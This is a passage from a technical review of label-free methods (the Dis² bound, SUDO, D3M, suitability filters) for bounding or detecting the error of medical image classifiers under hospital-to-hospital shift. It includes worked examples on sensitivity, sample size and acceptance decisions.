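Rosenfeld and Garg list Camelyon17 among their data sets but do not report the bound for either held-out hospital. Their results table gives only pooled figures, which probably leave out Camelyon17, and their plots separate results by training method rather than by data set.

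Later papers do not supply the figures. The data that Rosenfeld and Garg released do not include Camelyon17, according to Mishra and Liu's list. Marchant and colleagues name Camelyon17 when describing their replication, but they used the same released data and report no separate result for the hospitals. In their shift-by-shift table, they replaced Camelyon17 with photographs of wild animals because it has only two classes, which makes the three losses they compare equivalent. This left the table with no hospital data.

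The network that Vadlamani and colleagues tested had a true error of 3.4% at the training hospitals, and 21.3% and 32.7% at the two new ones. With 10,000 patches from each population and δ = 0.01, the sampling margin of the disagreement bound (Dis²) is 3.4 points. The bound holds for this network only if the critic's discrepancy is at least 14.5 points at the first new hospital and 25.9 at the second.

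### Why two classes are a hard case for Dis²

Many clinical classifiers have only two classes, and this affects both versions of Dis².

In the version whose critic uses the logits, a two-class network supplies two logits, which tend to mirror each other because training pushes them by equal amounts in opposite directions. If they mirror each other exactly, the critic has only a single score to work with. The classifier labels a patch as a tumour if its score is above 0, and a linear critic can only move this threshold or reverse the labels on either side of it. The largest possible discrepancy is then the largest change, up or down, in the share of patches whose scores lie between 0 and some other value.

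Such a critic cannot detect errors that leave the distribution of scores unchanged. Suppose that half the patches at both hospitals are tumours and that the classifier makes no errors on the source. At the new hospital, the stain makes it miss 20% of tumours and call 20% of normal patches tumours, with its usual confidence in both cases. It still calls half the patches tumours, and its scores have the same distribution as before. Every such critic has a discrepancy of 0, so the bound is the margin of 3.4%, but the true error is 20%. If the classifier instead missed 40% of tumours and raised no false alarms, the true error would still be 20%, but the share of patches called tumours would fall from 50% to 30%. A critic that calls every patch a tumour would have a discrepancy of 20 points, and the bound would hold.

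A critic on the features has the opposite problem. The classifier is a linear function of the features, so the critic can copy it and add a large amount to the "tumour" score whenever the new stain is present. The critic then matches the classifier on old patches but predicts "tumour" on every new patch, so the two disagree wherever the classifier predicts "normal". If the classifier predicts "normal" on half the new patches, the bound exceeds 50%, the error rate of guessing. If it predicts "tumour" on only 8% of them, the discrepancy is 92 percentage points.

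This requires that a linear rule can identify the stain from the features, and training might not find the critic. If training does find it, the feature version of the bound is almost uninformative for a rare-disease classifier, however accurate the classifier is.

### Estimates, rankings and alarms

Lu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of estimated and true performance at new clinical sites. The average error of their conformal accuracy estimate, described in the section on prediction sets, was as high as 26 points. They suggest that regulators could use such estimates because unusually low or high performance at a new site may indicate unidentified risks.

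Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*, take a different approach called SUDO. They applied it to skin images, tissue patches and clinical notes to identify unreliable predictions, choose between models and check for bias between groups of patients. The method gives the unlabelled cases temporary labels:

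1. Group the target cases by the classifier's predicted probability of disease.
2. Label every case in one group "diseased", and train a small classifier to tell these cases from source cases known to be healthy.
3. Label the same cases "healthy", and train another small classifier to tell them from source cases known to be diseased.
4. Test both on further labelled source cases. The more their performance differs, the more clearly the group belongs to one class.

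A group with a small difference probably mixes diseased and healthy patients, so predictions about it are unreliable. The differences are not error rates, and the method does not derive an upper bound on error from them.

A strong shift can also make the difference uninformative. If every target patch has a new stain, both small classifiers can separate their training data by stain alone. The labelled test patches all have the old stain, so one classifier labels them all healthy and the other labels them all diseased. If the two classes are equally common in the test, both classifiers score 50%, whatever the target patches contain. The method would then treat the group as unreliable, which is a cautious mistake.

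*Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) combines such differences into one score per model and uses it to rank six general-purpose chest X-ray models, across three shifts between hospitals and two ways of using the source labels. The rank correlation with true target performance reached 0.943, which for six models means the ranking was correct except for one swapped pair of neighbours.

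A random ranking of six models has a 6 in 720 chance of doing this well or better. If the six settings were independent, at least one of six random rankings would do so about 5% of the time. The paper describes the agreement as consistent across settings, which is better evidence than the highest value. Even a perfect ranking would not show whether the best model is good enough to use.

Other methods only raise an alarm, which is useful at a new hospital but does not distinguish an error of 10% from one of 40%. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* presents one such monitor, D3M, and tests it on Camelyon17, on a set of heart patients' records, and on clinical data from the GEMINI project. On the public data sets, including Camelyon17, the paper reports a high detection rate with controlled false alarms.

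Marchant and colleagues tested an alarm that uses a critic much like the one in Dis². They trained the critic to disagree with a deployed model on unlabelled target patients. If it disagrees more often than would be expected on source patients, the alarm signals a harmful shift. The data are records of heart patients with five levels of disease severity, and each experiment was repeated 500 times. The table gives the alarm's AUROC for two training losses. AUROC is the probability that the alarm scores a shifted sample above an unshifted one. The last column is the sampling margin Dis² would need with the same number of target patients, unlimited source data and δ = 0.01.

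| Target patients | AUROC, earlier loss | AUROC, new loss | Dis² margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 48 points |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 34 points |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.00 | 21 points |

Fifty patients are enough to detect this shift almost every time, but a bound on the error would still need a margin of 21 points. Detection needs less data because it only has to establish that disagreement between the critic and the deployed model has risen. It can also raise an alarm when the model's error has not increased, since a critic may disagree on unfamiliar patients whom the model classifies correctly.

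The next table puts the clinical tests side by side, including the chest X-ray task for which Breitholtz and Johansson mixed two collections.

| Study | Data and shift | Output | Comparison with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and Garg | Tissue patches, two new hospitals | Bound | No separate result for either hospital |
| Breitholtz and Johansson | Chest X-rays, shift created by mixing | Bound | Shown only in plots |
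| Lu and colleagues | Tissue patches, skin images and mammograms from new sites | Estimate | Off by 1 to 26 points on average |
| Kiyasseh and colleagues | Skin images, tissue patches, clinical notes | Reliability score | Not an error rate |
| *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* | Chest X-rays, three shifts between hospitals | Ranking | Rank correlation up to 0.943 |
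| *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* | Tissue patches, heart patients, hospital records | Alarm | Detection rate |
| Marchant and colleagues | Heart patients | Alarm | AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 |

None of these studies reports both a bound and the true error for an unmodified shift between hospitals, even in pathology, where the labels and code for such a test already exist.

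### Equal error, unequal sensitivity

A hospital may most need to know a classifier's *sensitivity*, the share of diseased patients it flags. Even a valid and tight bound on error can leave sensitivity uncertain, because when a disease is rare, missing most of the patients who have it adds little to the overall error.

The table shows invented results for one classifier at two hospitals. Each has 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have the disease.

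| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased and flagged | 450 | 150 |
| Diseased and missed | 50 | 350 |
| Healthy and flagged | 350 | 50 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 9,150 | 9,450 |
| **Error** | 4% | 4% |
| **Sensitivity** | 90% | 30% |
| **Diseased share of flagged patients** | 56% | 75% |

The classifier makes 400 errors at each hospital, but it misses seven times as many diseased patients at hospital B. A program that never flags anyone would have an error of 5%, only one percentage point higher than the classifier's.

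An error bound does imply a limit on sensitivity, although a weak one. Let *B* be the error bound and *p* the share of patients flagged, which a hospital can count without labels. Missed patients and false alarms together make up at most *B* of all patients. If *p* is larger than *B*, sensitivity is lowest when every error is a missed patient, so

sensitivity ≥ *p* / (*p* + *B*)

If *p* is smaller than *B*, every flagged patient could be a false alarm and the sensitivity could be 0.

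Hospital A flags 8% of its patients. If it knew that its error was at most 4%, it could conclude that its sensitivity is at least 67%. Hospital B flags only 2%, so with the same 4% bound its sensitivity could still be zero. To guarantee a sensitivity of 80%, hospital A would need an error bound of 2%, which is less than the 3.4-point margin of Dis² with 10,000 patients from each population.

### Can a method bound sensitivity directly?

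The error bounds in the preceding sections do not target sensitivity, but some of their assumptions lead to a bound on it.

The simplest bound assumes label shift, meaning that diseased patients look the same at both hospitals and only their proportion changes. Sensitivity then stays the same. A developer who measures 90% sensitivity on 500 labelled diseased patients from the source hospital can subtract a Hoeffding margin of 6.8 points and guarantee at least 83% at the new hospital. But the assumption fails if a new stain or scanner makes the disease look different, which is often why a hospital doubts the classifier.

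Under covariate shift with known weights, a developer can bound the share of diseased patients that a classifier misses by dividing an upper limit on the weighted share of all patients who are diseased and missed by a lower limit on the weighted share who are diseased. However, the margins on these limits can be too wide for the bound to be useful. With 10,000 source cases and a largest weight of 11, the Hoeffding margin is 16.7 percentage points. If only 5% of patients have the disease, an upper limit of 16.7% on the share who are diseased and missed doesn't rule out that the classifier misses all of them.

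Prediction sets that contain the true label at a fixed rate within every class come closer to what a hospital needs, because they limit how often a diseased patient's set omits "diseased". But Han and colleagues showed that guaranteeing this without target labels, or some link between source and target, can require adding many unnecessary labels to the sets. A set that contains both "diseased" and "healthy" also doesn't show whether the classifier would have flagged the patient.

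Estimating sensitivity is easier. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, the expected number of diseased patients in any group is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose that hospital A's 800 flagged patients have an average probability of 55%, and its 9,200 other patients an average of 0.6%. We would then estimate that the classifier flagged 440 diseased patients and missed 55, which gives a sensitivity of 89%.

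Small errors in the low probabilities change this estimate a lot. If the true rate among unflagged patients is 1.2% instead of 0.6%, the classifier misses 110 patients and its sensitivity is 80%, but overall error rises only from 4.2% to 4.7%. A method can therefore estimate overall error accurately on a rare disease and still give a badly wrong estimate of sensitivity.

### Changes in prevalence and labelling practice

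*Test-time Adaptation with Calibration of Medical Image Classification Nets* (2022) describes label shift as very common in medical diagnosis because disease frequencies vary by place and over time. If the new frequencies are known, developers can resample the training data or adjust the classifier's probabilities to match them. Without target labels, they usually have to estimate or assume these frequencies.

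A change in prevalence violates the covariate shift assumption whenever the image does not fully determine the diagnosis. Suppose a faint shadow on an X-ray is four times as common in patients with a disease as in patients without it. At a hospital where 5% of patients have the disease, a patient with the shadow has a 17% chance of having it. At a specialist clinic where 20% have the disease, the chance is 50%. If the classifier labels all patients with the shadow healthy, its error on them rises from 17% at the hospital to 50% at the clinic. Importance weighting from the hospital data would adjust for the higher frequency of shadows at the clinic but would still use the hospital's 17% error rate for these patients, so the weighted error would be too low.

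Hospitals can also label the same patients differently. Suppose 5 of every 100 patients clearly have a disease and 4 are borderline. The source hospital records the borderline patients as healthy, the new hospital records them as diseased, and the classifier reproduces the source labels perfectly. At the new hospital, the classifier's error is 4% and its sensitivity is 5/9, or 56%.

No method that compares inputs can detect this change, because the patients are the same at both hospitals. A Dis² critic would have a discrepancy of about 0. With 10,000 patients from each hospital, the bound would be about 3.4%, below the true error of 4%. Adding the λ term, which is 4 points here, would make the bound valid, but calculating λ requires target labels.

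It isn't clear that the 4% should count as error. If the two hospitals define the disease differently, the new hospital first has to decide which definition the classifier should follow.

### Small and dependent samples

A hospital that wants to check a classifier before using it may have only a few hundred recent scans. With 10,000 source cases and 500 target cases, the Dis² margin is 7.4 percentage points, so the error bound is 7.4% even if the classifier makes no source errors and the critic finds no discrepancy. If 5% of patients have the disease, that bound is higher than the 5% error of a classifier that never flags anyone.

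The true sensitivity is also hard to measure in a sample of this size. Five hundred scans would contain about 25 diseased patients. If the classifier flags 80% of them, the standard error is 8 points, so a study of this size could not reliably detect a gap of 5 or 10 points between a sensitivity bound and the true sensitivity.

A large sample can be misleading if it contains many images from each patient. Suppose a hospital cuts 10,000 patches from ten slides, and the critic's disagreements on two patches from the same slide have a correlation of 0.1. The patches then estimate the disagreement rate only about as precisely as 99 independent patches would. Hoeffding's inequality assumes independence, so a developer who enters 10,000 target patches and 10,000 source patches gets a margin of 3.4 points. With 99 independent target patches, the margin would be about 15 points, even with unlimited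 source data. Adding patches from the same ten slides would hardly reduce this margin, so the hospital would need slides from more patients.

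## How tight a bound must be to settle a decision

To act on an error bound, a hospital must first choose the largest error it will accept, τ. If the bound is at or below τ, the hospital can clear the classifier for use. If the bound is above τ, the decision remains open. The hospital can't reject the classifier on that basis, because the true error may still be well below τ.

### Which classifiers a bound can clear

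The bound equals the true error plus the gap, so a classifier is cleared only if

true error + gap ≤ τ

If the bound is 15 points above the true error, roughly the average gap for the logit version of Dis², a hospital that accepts at most 15% error can approve only a classifier that makes no errors. If it accepts up to 40%, it can approve any classifier with a true error of 25% or less. The table repeats this calculation for the average gaps reported in earlier sections. "None" means that the bound is too loose to approve even a perfect classifier.

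| Bound | Average gap | τ = 10% | τ = 20% | τ = 30% | τ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD, critic on logits | 12 points | none | 8% | 18% | 28% |
| Dis², critic on logits | 15 points | none | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Dis², critic on features | 28 points | none | none | 2% | 12% |
| Dis² on the 17 shifts in Marchant and colleagues, original loss | 32 points | none | none | none | 8% |
| The same shifts, new loss | 41 points | none | none | none | none |
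| Importance weights known, largest weight 11 (calculated margin) | 17 points | none | 3% | 13% | 23% |

The last row gives a calculated Hoeffding margin, for a fixed classifier tested on 10,000 labelled source cases, rather than a measured bound, because Breitholtz and Johansson show their measured bounds only in plots. The table omits the distance bounds and the conformal bound because nobody appears to have published a complete value of either alongside the true error on a natural shift.

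The gap between the bound and the true error varies widely between shifts. Among the 17 shifts that Marchant and colleagues list, the original loss gave a bound of 19% for a classifier with 9% error on re-collected CIFAR-10 images. A developer with τ = 20% could clear that classifier, but could not have if the gap had been the average 32 points. On distorted CIFAR-100 images, the gaps were about 50 points or more.

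### What the published averages imply about wrong decisions

A method does not lead to the right decision when τ falls between its output and the true error. If the output is below the true error, the developer accepts a classifier that is not good enough. If the output is above the true error, the developer cannot decide whether to accept a classifier that is good enough.

If τ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, the chance of a wrong decision on a given shift equals the distance between the method's output and the true error. A method's mean absolute error is therefore also its average rate of wrong decisions. The published coverage and shortfall figures split that rate between the two kinds of wrong decision. The two rows for Dis² on logits use figures from the earlier version of Rosenfeld and Garg's paper.

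| Method | Accepted but not good enough | Good enough but not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ATC, no added margin | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| Dis² on logits, no sampling margin | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| COT with a margin learned for 95% coverage | 0.4% | 13.6% |
| ODD on logits | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Dis² on logits | below 0.01% | 15.0% |
| Dis² on features | 0% | 28.1% |

Nearly all of ATC's wrong decisions are false acceptances, while nearly all of Dis²'s are missed opportunities, where a good classifier goes unused. Dis² on logits does better than plain ATC if a false acceptance is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a missed opportunity.

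In practice, values of the error limit τ are not spread evenly, and few hospitals would consider a limit of 80%. If τ is always below 50%, the rates could be up to twice as high. The false acceptance rate for Dis² is also based on a single violation among 90 predictions, so it could easily be higher on new shifts.

### How many labelled cases would do the same job

Labelling a random sample of target cases also gives an upper limit on the error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of *g* requires

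*n* = ln(1/δ) / (2*g*²)

labels. At δ = 0.01, that is 103 labels for 15 points and 30 labels for 28 points.

An exact binomial limit needs fewer labels when the classifier makes few errors. This limit is the error rate at which a sample would contain no more errors than were observed with probability δ. The table gives the number of labels needed to bring the limit within 15 or 28 percentage points of the sample's error rate, using sample sizes at which that rate corresponds to a whole number of errors. All of these figures are calculations, not experimental results.

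| Error in the labelled sample | Labels for 15 points | Labels for 28 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29 | 15 |
| 5% | 40 | 20 |
| 10% | 50 | 20 |
| 20% | 60 | 20 |
| Any (Hoeffding) | 103 | 30 |

For a decision at τ = 20%, a hospital could label 100 random cases and accept the classifier if it gets at most 10 of them wrong. A classifier with a true error of 20% or more would pass less than 1% of the time, compared with 58% for one with a true error of 10% and 99% for one with 5%. A Dis² bound 15 points above the true error would be 20% for the 5% classifier, which would only just pass, and 25% for the 10% classifier, which would always fail.

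The labelled sample requires no assumption about how source and target are related. But it must be a random sample of independent target cases, so 100 patches from two slides would not be enough.

Checking sensitivity takes more labels. If a classifier flags 29 out of 29 diseased patients, the hospital can conclude that the classifier's sensitivity is at least 85%, again at δ = 0.01. But if 5% of patients have the disease, the hospital must label about 580 patients to find 29 who have it. Han and colleagues account for this extra labelling separately in their analysis of prediction sets, where the number of labels drawn from an unsorted stream depends on how common each class is.

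### When labels come too late

A pathologist can label 100 tissue patches before a hospital starts using a tumour classifier, so a bound with a gap of 15 points is of little use there. Labels can be harder to get for other tasks. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) lists three obstacles: experts may be scarce, the true label may be impossible to observe, or it may arrive much later, as when the label is whether a released offender commits another crime. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) gives medical diagnosis and credit scoring as cases where predictions concern future outcomes.

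It matters how long the true outcomes take to arrive. One of the tasks in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* is to predict whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. A hospital could run such a model for a few weeks without acting on its predictions and then count the errors, but a parole board testing a model this way would have to wait years.

Some labels can never be observed. For example, if a model predicts how a patient would fare without treatment, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right once the patient is treated. A label-free bound may then be the only number available for the model's error on treated patients, but the bound's validity can't be checked either.

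A loose bound is therefore most useful when labels cannot be obtained and a high error is acceptable. For example, a 62-class land-use classifier with a 40% error rate may still help analysts decide which images to look at first. A developer who needs an error below 10% could not use any bound in the first table, except on shifts where the gap is far below average.

### What more data would shrink

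Unlabelled cases are usually cheap, so it matters how much of the gap they can remove.

| Bound | Shrinks with more data | Does not shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Sampling margins on source error and on the distance | The distance between the populations; λ |
| Importance-weighted | The penalty or margin, with more labelled source cases | The largest weight, which multiplies that penalty or margin |
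| Conformal | Margins on set coverage and on the share of sets with several labels | The miss rate α chosen by the developer; the share itself |
| Dis² | The Hoeffding margin | The critic's excess disagreement |

For Dis² on logits, the sampling margin makes up about 10 points of the 15-point gap. With 10,000 cases from each population, the margin would be 3.4 points. If the critic's part stayed at 5 points, the gap would be about 8 points, and a hospital with τ = 20% could clear classifiers with a true error of up to about 12%. Matching that gap with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 330 target labels, compared with 103 for the 15-point gap. If the labelled source sample and the unlabelled target sample both grew without limit, the gap would fall to 5 points, and matching it would take about 920 target labels. With only 10,000 source cases, the margin would still be 3 points even with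 unlimited target cases.

The feature version of the bound gains less from more data. If its margin is also about 10 points, a gap of 18 points would remain however much data the developer collected, and labeling 72 examples would give a gap of the same size.

Removing the sampling margin would let through more good classifiers but also some bad ones, since a quarter of the logit bounds fell below the true error without it. Rosenfeld and Garg explain why the critic may still be too weak with a large sample. The trained critic's discrepancy can fall short of the best critic's by two amounts. The first shrinks as the smaller of the two samples grows. The second depends on how closely the training loss tracks actual disagreement, and more data does not remove it.

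For importance weighting, the extra data have to be labelled source cases. If the weights are known and the largest is 11, a margin of 5 points requires about 111,000 of them, compared with about 920 labelled target cases. The ratio, 121, is the square of the largest weight.

### Accepting classifiers on the WILDS data

Pouget and colleagues tested a label-free method by the decisions it led to. Their *suitability filter* checks whether a classifier's accuracy on new data is at most a chosen margin *m* below its accuracy on labelled test data. It works as follows:

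1. For each case, compute twelve numbers from the classifier's output, such as its highest probability and the difference between its two largest logits.
2. On labelled source data kept out of training, fit a logistic regression that predicts from these numbers whether the classifier is right.
3. Average the predicted probabilities of being right over the labelled test data, and separately over the new data.
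4. Use a one-sided statistical test to decide whether the second average is at most *m* below the first. If the test is significant at the 5% level, return "suitable", and otherwise "inconclusive".

A small sample leads to "inconclusive" because the test starts by assuming that the classifier has become too inaccurate. The margin *m* is relative to the source error, so a developer with an absolute error limit τ would set *m* to τ minus the source error. On the FMoW satellite images, source accuracy was around 60%, so with *m* = 0, "suitable" means an error of no more than about 40%.

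The table gives the results for *m* = 0. CivilComments is a collection of online comments, which Pouget and colleagues divided by which identity group they mention.

| New data | Correct decisions | Unsuitable cases accepted |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW, same years as training | 81.8% | 2.7% |
| FMoW, later years | 91.9% | 1.8% |
| RxRx1, same laboratory batches | 100% | 0% |
| RxRx1, new batches | 97.5% | 3.1% |
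| CivilComments, identity groups | 93.3% | 0.2% |

The paper does not report the rate of false rejections, but one can estimate it for the later satellite images by subtracting false acceptances from all wrong decisions. Unsuitable cases were nearly three times as common as suitable ones. If the ratio was exactly three, the filter wrongly rejected about 27% of the suitable cases.

On FMoW, it never accepted a classifier whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, across 8,400 such experiments out of nearly 29,000. It accepted over 80% of classifiers whose accuracy had risen by more than 3 points, and all of those whose accuracy had risen by more than 6 points.

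The evidence is weaker than the number of experiments suggests, because the experiments use only 46 groups of satellite images and three trained networks, and the groups overlap. For example, images from Europe in 2016 also appear in the groups for Europe and for 2016. On RxRx1 the decisions were often easy, because accuracy ranged from 2% to 50% across groups of cells.

A margin of 0 also suits the filter. Pouget and colleagues found that it often overestimated accuracy on new data, and that the overestimate grew as accuracy fell, but more slowly than the fall itself. Suppose accuracy falls by 8 points and the filter overestimates it by 4. The estimated fall is then 4 points, so the filter would correctly reject the classifier with *m* = 0 but wrongly accept it with *m* = 5. In a further test with a margin of 5 points, they found a raised rate of false acceptances.

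They prove that the false acceptance rate stays below the chosen level if the developer corrects *m* for the overestimate, and state that no guarantee is possible without knowing the overestimate. In practice, they suggest estimating it from a small labelled target sample. With 100 labels and an accuracy near 60%, that estimate could have a standard error of up to 5 points, as large as the margin it is meant to correct. The developer could also use the same labels to test the classifier directly.

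A filter's performance also depends on which output numbers it uses. On the later satellite images, a filter that used only the *energy*, a single number summarizing all the logits, made as many correct decisions as the full filter and accepted 0.8% of unsuitable cases. A filter that used only the spread of the logits accepted 81% of them.

### Treating a silent alarm as approval

A hospital can also base its decisions on an alarm for harmful shifts, using the classifier until the alarm goes off. D3M, the monitor from *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, samples many alternative versions of the network's last layer, all compatible with the source data. It records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the deployed classifier. It raises an alarm if that rate on a batch of new cases is above the 90th percentile of the rates on source batches.

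The table shows how often D3M and Detectron missed a harmful shift, with D3M first in each cell. Detectron is an earlier method, from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), that trains new classifiers to disagree with the deployed one.

| Data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 11%, 3% | 7%, 0% | 1%, 4% |
| CIFAR-10, re-collected | 60%, 63% | 55%, 46% | 26%, 17% |
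| Heart patients, other hospitals | 62%, 76% | 75%, 43% | 31%, 18% |

If a hospital treats the absence of an alarm as approval, these are its false acceptance rates. With 20 heart patients, D3M would have let through three out of four harmful shifts. When the sample is small, an alarm is less likely to go off, whereas the suitability filter is more likely to return "inconclusive". A hospital that wants to avoid false acceptances should therefore start by assuming that the classifier is not good enough.

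D3M's false alarm rate was below 10% on unshifted source data. The study also tested D3M on a natural shift, in which a model trained on hospital records from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later half-years. D3M rarely raised an alarm. Dis² is less suited to such cases, because its bound includes the critic's disagreement even when accuracy has not changed.

Neither D3M nor Detectron lets the hospital set τ, but the method of Amoukou and colleagues does allow a chosen tolerance. They train a second model to predict the first model's errors, flag the cases where it predicts a large one, and raise an alarm when the share of flagged cases has risen by more than the tolerance plus a margin for uncertainty. This limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, provided that cases flagged despite having small errors make up no larger a share of all production cases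 than they did of all source cases.

It does not offer similar protection against missed harm. In the paper's tests on tabular data, the second model caught between 40% and 90% of the cases with large errors. If it catches 40%, a 10-point rise in the share of such cases raises the flagged share by only about 4 points, which a test with a 5-point tolerance would not detect.
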